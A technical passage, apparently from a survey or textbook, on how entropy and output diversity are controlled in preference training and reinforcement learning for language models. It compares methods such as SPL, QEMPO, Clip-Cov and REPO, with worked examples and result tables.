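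The exponent β/α also evens out the probabilities of answers that earn the same reward, which no setting of an ordinary KL penalty can do. Under SPL with α = 2β, a 15-to-1 ratio between two such answers in the reference policy shrinks to the square root of 15, or about 4 to 1.

### When 80% of people prefer one answer

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits this preference rate exactly scores A higher by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy favours A by 4^(1/α) to 1.

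| α, with β = 0.1 | α/β | Odds of A over B | Share of responses giving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 | 4^10, about 1,050,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

At α = 1, the policy reproduces the split among annotators. If a single set of scores can describe the annotators' rankings, the result extends to more than two answers, and the policy gives each answer as often as annotators rank it first. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already proposed an entropy term for this purpose, with no weight to tune.

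An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would also give 80/20 here, because the reference is neutral. If the reference instead favoured A by 10 to 1, the ordinary penalty would give 40 to 1, whereas SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give about 5 to 1. With a neutral reference, the α that gives 80/20 depends on the scale of the reward. It is 1 here, but many training pipelines normalise rewards, and dividing them all by 3 would make it a third as large.

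Whether an 80/20 split is desirable depends on why the annotators disagreed. On a contested political question, the minority view may deserve a fifth of the responses. But if one answer is better and annotators pick the worse one a fifth of the time, a policy with α = 1 will give the worse answer 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the human preference dataset they used for chat, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. A sharper policy filters out noise much as a majority vote would. They got their best results with α between β and 1.

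### Temperature on whole responses

The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and renormalized. Temperature scaling is the same operation, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Ordinary temperature sampling instead scales each next-token distribution and renormalizes it by a factor that depends on the text so far.

Suppose a policy begins a two-word response with "grey" 60% of the time and "small" 40%. After "grey", it writes "cat" 50% of the time and each of 50 unusual words 1% of the time. After "small", it writes "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30%.

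| Response | Temperature 1 | Token temperature 2 | Whole-response temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey cat" | 30% | 7% | 10.3% |
| "small dog" | 28% | 27% | 10.0% |
| "small cat" | 12% | 18% | 6.5% |
| 50 odd responses, in total | 30% | 48% | 73% |

Whole-response temperature preserves the ranking, so "grey cat" is still the most likely response. Token temperature makes it less likely than both "small" responses. Slocum and colleagues cite the preserved ranking as an important advantage of their method. But the odd responses gain even more probability under whole-response temperature, because there are so many of them. The exact SPL optimum could therefore be less coherent than ordinary high-temperature sampling.

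In practice, SPL's outputs were much more coherent, most likely because training never reaches that optimum. Training starts from a fluent model, and the loss compares only responses in the preference data, most of which are fluent. The loss does not specify how much probability the policy should give to gibberish.

### What Soft Preference Learning gained and lost

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct with β at 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. The DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia when prompted for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. At a token temperature of 1.4, its stories varied in their details but often broke down into strings of non-words. SPL at α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with far fewer such errors.

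They then plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures, giving nine curves. SPL had a better trade-off than token temperature on all nine. They also tried DPO with sampling rules that drop improbable tokens, such as min-p, which here discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. SPL beat all of these on six of the nine curves. At very high α its quality dropped too, but the text mostly stayed readable.

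To test mathematics, they trained another version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 200 from MATH (harder competition problems). A GSM8K problem counted as easy if a separate Mistral model solved it within 4 samples, and as hard if that model needed more than 64. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution.

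| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

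On hard GSM8K problems, SPL gained almost 10 points over DPO at 128 samples and matched DPO's final score with 84. This gain appears at α/β = 1.1, but at 1.2 SPL does worse than DPO. Sampling the DPO model at a token temperature of 1.1 achieves more than half of the gain without retraining. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and SPL did better on hard MATH. On easy problems with one sample, SPL lost about 10 points.

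For any single problem, the best temperature is the one at which each sample is most likely to be correct, no matter how many samples the system draws. Drawing many samples favours higher temperatures only across a set of problems, where the easy ones get solved anyway. Repetition also wastes samples. Of the DPO model's 128 solutions, 30 to 40% duplicated earlier ones, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

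SPL also improved calibration, the match between the probability a model gives to an answer and how often that answer is right. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. SPL with a higher α/β was better calibrated than even the starting model, with about the same accuracy as DPO. The theory fits this setting best because there are only four possible answers and none of them is gibberish.

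### Entropy without a reference policy

Setting β to zero removes the reference policy and leaves E[r] + α · H(π), the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its optimum is exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x), which gives responses with the same reward the same probability, however odd they are.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that this objective underlies a popular method, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). Applying the derivation of DPO to this objective gives the loss −log σ(α log π(y₁ | x) − α log π(y₂ | x)). SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. These two additions do not follow from the entropy objective, but SimPO includes them because they help in practice.

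SimPO works well on fixed preference pairs, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the same objective works when the policy generates its own responses during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO and a reward model. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus of −(α/length) · log π(y | x) for each summary. Dividing by length stops the policy from increasing its bonus just by writing longer summaries. They tried six values of α from 0.01 to 0.5 and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

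The main danger in this kind of training is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. With an ordinary KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but with the entropy bonus all the models over-optimised at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably. The 1B model also beat its fine-tuned starting point, but it did about as well with α = 0, so its stability did not come from the bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimised with all six values of α, even at half that rate, and never beat its starting point.

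The entropy bonus shrank during training in the stable runs and grew in the over-optimised ones, so higher entropy was a symptom of failure. Çağatan and Akgün then reversed the sign to penalise entropy. At 10⁻⁶, this prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model for two of the six weights, one of which matched the KL penalty's win rates. Neither the entropy penalty nor a much stricter limit on the size of each update prevented over-optimisation in the 2.8B model. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be chance.

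Their explanation is that an entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference. Suppose a policy drifts into writing strange 50-token summaries, with an average log-probability per token of −3 under the policy and −6 under the reference. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 subtracts 0.05 × 50 × 3 = 7.5 from the reward. An entropy bonus with α = 0.05, averaged over tokens, adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, whether the summary is original or nonsense.

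The example also shows that the comparison covers only weak entropy bonuses. The bonus is divided by length, so even the largest one tested puts a weight of only about 0.01 on the entropy of a 50-token summary, a fifth of the weight in the KL penalty. The experiment shows that a weak bonus does not prevent over-optimisation. It did not test a strong bonus, though there are good theoretical reasons to expect one to do worse.

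SimPO avoids the problem partly because the policy never trains on its own drifting output, but it can still over-optimise at some settings. Çağatan and Akgün's 1B model did so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every margin they tried, and performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### How an entropy term promotes improbable tokens

A similar failure occurs in supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward model to exploit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, added an entropy term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Write p(v) for the share of the training data in which token v comes next and f(v) for the model's probability. The quantity to maximise at each position is

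Σ_v p(v) log f(v) + γ · H(f),

and its derivative with respect to f(v) is

p(v)/f(v) + γ(−log f(v) − 1).

For a token that never appears in this position, p(v) is zero and only the entropy part remains. This part grows without limit as f(v) approaches zero, so the pressure to raise a token's probability is greatest for the least probable tokens. Training adjusts the network's scores for tokens rather than their probabilities, which slows the increase but does not change the optimum.

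That optimum is easy to calculate when only one token is correct. All the other tokens have the same derivative at the same probability, so they end up equally likely, whether they are sensible alternatives or characters from another alphabet. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and γ = 0.1, the value that Li and colleagues found best, the correct token gets about 77% of the probability. The other 23% is split among the rest of the vocabulary, at about two in a million each.

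The effect is less extreme in a trained network, but Li and colleagues still saw it. In a mostly normal paragraph about a documentary on Atlantis, their version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote "documentaryéhoFLICT" and ended with "python".

Their alternative, GEM, sharpens the model's current distribution f into a second distribution q, proportional to f^(1/0.7) in their main experiments. Training raises the probability of tokens that are more common in the data than in q and lowers the probability of those that are less common. Because q gives improbable tokens even less probability than f does, training barely changes them. At the optimum, f is proportional to p^0.7, where p is the data's distribution. This flattens p much as SPL flattens the reference policy's distribution, but a token that never occurs in the data still has zero probability.

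GEM raised the average token entropy from 0.42 to 0.76. The share of programming problems solved within 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 33%. So entropy could rise without lowering quality, depending on which tokens received the extra probability.

### Quality-constrained entropy maximisation

If unrestricted entropy rewards nonsense, one obvious reply is to maximise entropy only among policies that are good enough. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, set the problem up as

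maximise H(π), subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R,

where R is the average reward of the optimal RLHF policy. They call the method QEMPO. The solution is exp(λ · r(x, y))/Z(x), with λ just large enough to meet the constraint. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the reference policy.

The solution has the same form as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with α = 1/λ. To train on preference pairs, Pan and colleagues substitute it into the preference model and minimise −log σ((1/λ)(log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x))), which is the SimPO loss without the length correction or the margin. They choose 1/λ = 0.004 by hand instead of calculating λ from the constraint, so nothing in offline training checks that the average reward stays above R.

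QEMPO-KL is also SPL under another name. In the main setting, its loss puts a weight of 0.014 on log π and 0.01 on log π_ref, which is SPL at a whole-response temperature of 1.4. Pan and colleagues include SPL as a baseline and attribute its unstable results to the separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy. This can't fully explain the results, because QEMPO-KL separates those weights too. The two rows in the comparison must differ in their coefficients or other training details.

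Four instruction-tuned models were trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o rated the quality of their answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, out of 10. The diversity score averages measures of variation in wording, meaning and sentence structure. Each table cell gives the diversity score, then the quality score.

| Model | Before training | RLHF baseline | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
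| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3; 6.00 | 40.4; 6.30 | 42.7; 6.29 | 42.9; 6.54 | 42.5; 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3; 5.32 | 41.8; 5.68 | 43.6; 5.15 | 43.8; 5.82 | 44.1; 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3; 7.78 | 37.0; 7.90 | 40.8; 7.82 | 38.7; 7.92 | 38.3; 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5; 7.67 | 38.0; 7.80 | 37.2; 6.71 | 39.2; 7.84 | 39.7; 7.31 |

QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than the RLHF baseline on all four models with no loss of quality, and it uses less memory because it needs no reference policy. QEMPO-KL lowered quality by half a point on the largest Llama model. The diversity gains were small, at 1 to 4 points for wording and 1 to 2 points for meaning.

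The theory does not explain these gains. With 1/λ = 0.004, the optimal policy would turn an 80/20 preference into odds of 4^250 to 1, far more extreme than the baseline's 4^100 to 1. Pan and colleagues prove that QEMPO has higher entropy than QEMPO-KL only if λ is below a limit. At their settings, the limit is about 71 and λ is 250. One pass through the data at a low learning rate probably leaves every policy in the table far from its optimum, so the shape of the loss early in training matters more than the optimum itself.

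The quality floor did matter when they trained a model on its own answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. QEMPO adds a term that pushes the sampled answers towards equal probability. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply, because the model could still improve the objective on problems it got wrong by spreading probability more evenly across its answers. They fixed this by applying the term only where the outputs were correct, which in their code means problems where every sampled answer is right. Training then became stable, and the model matched the RLHF baseline on single attempts and passed it as the number of attempts grew, most clearly on the harder test sets.

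### Why entropy needs a reference or a floor

Nonsensical responses far outnumber sensible ones. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about e^588 responses of 50 tokens. Suppose e^100 of them are sensible, which allows about seven reasonable choices at every step, and that each scores 10 points higher than any nonsensical response. Under pure entropy maximisation, the odds of a sensible response over a nonsensical one are then about e^(10/α) to e^488, so sensible responses get most of the probability only if α is below about 0.02. But at that value an 80/20 preference becomes odds of 4^50 to 1, so no choice of α gives both coherent text and proportional representation.

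A reference policy solves this because nearly all its probability is already on sensible text. In the extreme case, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that a response with zero probability under the reference cannot gain any under a KL penalty. The protection weakens as α rises above β, because the exponent β/α flattens the reference and restores some weight to its long tail. If fine-tuning has narrowed the reference policy, it also gives low probability to many good responses.

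A floor on *average* reward doesn't solve the problem, because it forces α to be small enough for sensible responses to outweigh nonsense, and a small α exaggerates majority preferences. Applying the floor to each response avoids this by removing bad responses before entropy has any effect, but it requires a way to recognise them. Reward models are unreliable at this on text unlike their training data, and an entropy bonus pushes the language model towards such text.

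With a checker, a developer can combine both protections. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) observes that a policy loses entropy when it gives fewer wrong answers, even if its correct answers remain just as varied. An ordinary KL penalty discourages both the reduction in wrong answers and any loss of variety among correct ones. The paper's conditional KL penalty applies only to correct answers, keeping their relative probabilities close to those of the original model while allowing the policy to stop giving wrong answers. On several mathematics datasets, it performed better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

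## Controlling entropy in reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Training on verifiable rewards usually drives token entropy close to zero, mostly in the first few hundred updates. This hinders training because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when its sampled responses all succeed or all fail, and a narrower policy produces these uniform results more often. Developers control entropy mainly to keep the policy finding new solutions, with any extra variety in the finished model as a side benefit.

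### Why token entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a rule for how one small update changes the entropy of a next-token distribution. Let Δz(v) be the change in the network's score for token v. Then

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v)),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the scores rise mostly for tokens that were already likely. Under the basic policy gradient, Δz(v) = η · π(v) · A(v), where η is the step size and A(v) is the token's advantage. This is the same product of probability and advantage that Sinha and colleagues used for whole answers.

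Suppose a policy is partway through an algebra problem and has three options for the next token. The table shows how often each leads to a correct answer. The probability-weighted average of these rates is 0.68, and a token's advantage is its rate minus that average. The step size is 1, far larger than in practice, to make the changes visible.

| Token | Probability | Chance of a correct answer | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
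|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "factor" | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.084 | 0.725 |
| "expand" | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.036 | 0.184 |
| "substitute" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.48 | −0.048 | 0.091 |

With natural logarithms, entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.762. Each token's contribution to the covariance is the product of its probability, its log-probability minus the average log-probability (−0.802), and its score change minus the average score change (+0.047). The three contributions are 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014, which add up to 0.039, close to the actual fall of 0.040. More than two thirds of the total comes from the two unlikely tokens, which lose probability.

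If "substitute" always led to a correct answer and the other two did so half the time, the covariance would be −0.016 and entropy would rise to 0.818. Negative covariance occurs less often in practice, because a model's more likely tokens tend to be its better ones. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems, where the model's confidence was most reliable.

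In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort the updates into four cases. A token counts as likely here if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.45 in the example.

| | Response with positive advantage | Response with negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most of the controls below strengthen or weaken one of these four cells.

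Reusing samples makes entropy fall faster. To save compute, developers often split a batch of responses into several parts and update the policy after each, so later updates use responses generated by an older version of the policy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Narrow training data also lowered entropy. With one update per batch but only 616 problems, final entropy was between 0.02 and 0.03.

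### Whether accuracy has to be paid for in entropy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R on held-out problems followed average token entropy H closely during training:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

Each curve needed only two coefficients, a and b, which were fitted separately for each model and type of data but were the same for three training algorithms. The experiments covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

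The formula implies that accuracy can be at most b − a, reached when entropy is zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.65, for example, accuracy is 29% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero. Nearly all the improvement has happened by the time entropy is low. This matches the training runs, in which, on average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

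Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left. The fit alone can't establish this, because in an uncontrolled run both quantities change quickly at first and then level off. A smooth curve will therefore connect them whether or not entropy limits accuracy. Testing the claim requires keeping entropy high and checking whether accuracy still rises.

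To test this, Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy before training, 0.366, and used an adaptive bonus to keep it near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the two were almost equal, at 45.4% and 45.0%, although the controlled model finished with 17 times the entropy. The policy can therefore become more accurate without losing entropy, but preserving entropy improved accuracy only slightly.

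*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives and found no stable relation between their ranking by entropy and their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 77.2% for the best of the six. Each objective had only one run per model size.

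The strongest evidence that entropy matters comes from a task that needs more exploration. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Runs with more entropy over all of training reached higher test accuracy, while entropy in the last few steps made little difference. The pattern was weaker on AIME, possibly because Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for such problems, leaving less to discover.

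### Fixed and adaptive bonuses

The oldest control is an entropy bonus with a fixed weight α. In Cui and colleagues' runs, α = 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 held entropy steady, and 0.01 made it explode. Even at 0.005, the model did no better than the alternatives. In Jin and colleagues' setup, 0.001 slowed the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. The usable range is therefore narrow and depends on the model and the training setup.

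One likely reason for the explosions is that the bonus keeps raising entropy even when the reward provides no training signal. As the policy becomes more random, it gets more problems wrong. Once every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus is left to train the policy.

A KL penalty towards the starting model also held entropy steady for Cui and colleagues, but accuracy fell.

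The adaptive version replaces the fixed weight with a target entropy δ. Jin and colleagues attribute the rule to the developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. After each step, the weight c rises by a small amount if entropy is below δ and falls by the same amount otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below δ. In Jin and colleagues' run, entropy first dropped sharply, recovered as the weight increased, then fluctuated around the target. This method removes most of the guesswork about α, but it still requires choosing δ. With δ = 0.2 instead of 0.366, average accuracy was 43.1%, lower than with no entropy control.

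### Raising the upper clipping bound

PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the response was sampled. A token stops receiving updates once this ratio rises above 1 + ε_high in a response with positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε_low in a response with negative advantage. Both ε_high and ε_low are normally 0.2.

The upper bound limits only unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit it, which is impossible, while a token with probability 0.01 hits it at 0.012. If the less likely token reached the bound in ten consecutive batches, its probability would climb to about 0.06. With ε_high at 0.28, the value used in a widely copied 2025 recipe called DAPO, it would reach about 0.12. Raising the bound therefore lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, which raises entropy.

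In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.539, well above the starting level. Raising ε_low to 0.28 instead made the collapse slightly worse, because it let training push unlikely tokens down further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing each bound entirely. Entropy rose without the upper bound and fell without the lower one.

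Raising the bound does not limit how far entropy can rise. Cui and colleagues saw early gains from the higher bound, followed by instability and declining accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues also had DAPO runs in which entropy grew out of control. Their variant, ADAPO, adjusts the bound to keep entropy near its starting value. It multiplies ε_high by 1.05 when entropy is below that value and by 0.95 when it is above, keeping ε_high between 0.2 and 0.32.

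Petrenko and colleagues also traced some entropy collapses to rounding error. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and rounding makes the computed ratio slightly too high on average. Tokens then hit the upper bound too early and the lower bound too late, the reverse of what DAPO is designed to do. The error changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when they removed it and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in DAPO training on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Some collapses that other researchers have reported may have had the same cause.

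### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' own controls act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. For each token in a batch, they compute

(log π − average log π) × (A − average A).

At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov randomly picks up to 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with a product between 1 and 5 and drops them from the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products, 0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model, and penalises any change from their probabilities at sampling time.

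| Average over seven mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Upper bound raised to 0.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Arithmetic suggests that the tokens Clip-Cov drops are almost entirely unlikely tokens in wrong responses, which the update was about to make even less likely. This differs from the usual explanation, that these methods restrain confident tokens in correct responses. With eight responses per prompt, as in these runs, an advantage can't be higher than about 2.65. A log-probability can't be higher than zero, so if the batch average is −0.37, the starting level of Jin and colleagues' model, a token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most 0.37. A token in a correct response can therefore score at most about 0.98 (2.65 × 0.37), which is below Clip-Cov's threshold of 1. Yu and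 colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the extreme values in their runs were more concentrated in failed responses.

Hao and colleagues criticise the product itself because it compares tokens from different prompts and positions, whereas the theorem is about alternatives at a single position. They found almost no correlation between the product and the actual change in a token's entropy (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08), while their own formula reached 0.61 to 0.72. The theorem predicts entropy changes much better when researchers apply it as stated. Yu and colleagues used the full vocabulary at each position and correctly predicted the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

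In one of the failed runs, which used Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps late in training and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response was wrong, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on.

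Other runs fail much sooner. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The next two versions overcorrected, and entropy exploded. Raising the upper bound was not enough by itself. In the fifth version, which used Clip-Cov, entropy still oscillated, but the swings shrank over time.

### Reweighting responses with positive advantage

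Jin and colleagues argue that most of the entropy loss comes from tokens with positive advantage. Most of these tokens already have high probability, because those are the ones a policy usually samples, and rewarding them concentrates the distribution. Each contributes little to the loss, but there are many of them. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. Both models were less accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

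Their control multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight λ between 0 and 1. After each step, λ drops by 0.05 if entropy is below the target and rises by 0.05 otherwise. The table compares it with the other controls on the same model. Accuracy is the average over 64 samples per problem. The last column covers a coding test and an instruction-following test, both unlike the training data.

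| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: pass@64 | Other tasks: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| Upper bound raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
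| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Positive reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

The accuracy figures are too close to rank the methods, and the gains that Cui and colleagues reported for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do not reappear. The controls seem to improve coverage in mathematics, although three of the five tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so solving one more problem on one of them adds at least half a point to the average. But Clip-Cov also leads GRPO with four updates on the larger MATH500 test, where its pass@64 was 95.8%, compared with 90.8% for GRPO.

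Without any entropy control, GRPO with one update per batch had about the same coverage as most of the entropy-control methods. On the other tasks, it had the best coverage of any trained model in the table, but less than the untrained model. A developer who can generate a new batch of samples for every update may not need a more elaborate method.

Several methods try to encourage exploration by giving larger advantages to tokens at positions where entropy is high. Hao and colleagues point out that entropy changes fastest at those positions, so once it starts to fall, the larger advantages make it fall faster. They observed this in two such methods. Their alternative, STEER, estimates how much each token will change entropy and gives less weight to tokens with a very large estimated change. They report better accuracy than with earlier controls on six mathematics and three coding tests.

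### Entropy-preserving objectives from 2026

An exact entropy bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Petrenko and colleagues avoid this with REPO, which changes the advantage instead:

A′ = A − β_s · L,

where L is the sampled token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position, and β_s is an adjustable weight. They prove that this has the same expected gradient as an entropy bonus with weight β_s, although the computer needs only the log-probability of the sampled token.

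REPO-R, the most tested version, sets β_s to ζ · |A|. If ζ is 0.05 and a token's log-probability is 3 below the average, the token's advantage rises from +1 to +1.15 in a correct response and from −1 to −0.85 in a wrong one. Training therefore reinforces unlikely tokens more in correct responses and penalizes them less in wrong ones. A controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. If halving ζ doesn't stop entropy from rising, the controller makes ζ negative to push entropy down.

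REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify, GRPO and DAPO. The clearest benefit appeared when Petrenko and colleagues trained a model on one task and then on another. A model trained with GRPO on AIME then learned AppWorld poorly because it no longer explored. A model trained with REPO-R on AIME still learned AppWorld well. Reversing the order of the tasks gave the same pattern.

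Their best AppWorld result, however, came from RLOO, which makes one update per batch and uses no explicit entropy control. With the more precise number format, the model trained this way solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest scores on that benchmark at the time. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' result for single updates. The method is slower, though, because sampling and training have to take turns.

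*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies a related idea, a lower bound on entropy, to training on very few examples, where collapse is especially likely.

### When a bonus helps and when a penalty does

All these controls treat entropy as one quantity, although it mixes uncertainty in correct responses with uncertainty in wrong ones. Yu and colleagues show that average token entropy is a weighted average of the entropy in these two groups, with the policy's success and failure rates as the weights. For example, if entropy stays at 0.2 in correct responses and 0.4 in wrong ones while accuracy rises from 20% to 70%, overall entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.26. In their experiments, wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones in all 12 final models they compared.

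This helps explain why some researchers report gains from raising entropy and others from lowering it. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an entropy bonus and an entropy penalty on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target, often with many possible solutions. The bonus improved results on Countdown and the penalty made them worse, while the reverse was true on MATH500. They then counted the different correct solutions per problem on four tasks and measured how a bonus changed pass@8.

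| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of a bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

We would expect this order if a bonus reduced correctness somewhat on every task and made up for the loss only on tasks with many solutions to find. But four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and these differ in more than the number of solutions. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus slightly raised accuracy on MATH500, from 72.1% to 74.0%, so the way a developer applies the bonus matters as well as the task.

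Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, applies a bonus to correct responses and a penalty to wrong ones. With log π(y) as the log-probability of the whole response at sampling time, the new advantage is

A − γ_p · log π(y) if the response is correct, and A + γ_n · log π(y) if it is wrong.

The Countdown experiments used γ_p = 0.03 and γ_n = 0.01. A correct response with log-probability −50 gains 1.5, while a more likely one with log-probability −20 gains 0.6. A wrong response with log-probability −50 loses 0.5. The policy therefore spreads out over correct solutions and concentrates its errors on fewer wrong ones. As written, the rule also favours long correct responses over short ones, because log-probability falls with length.

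Compared with GRPO on five mathematics tests, the method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. The comparison with the untrained model is less even:

| Samples per problem | GRPO minus untrained model | Differential smoothing minus untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
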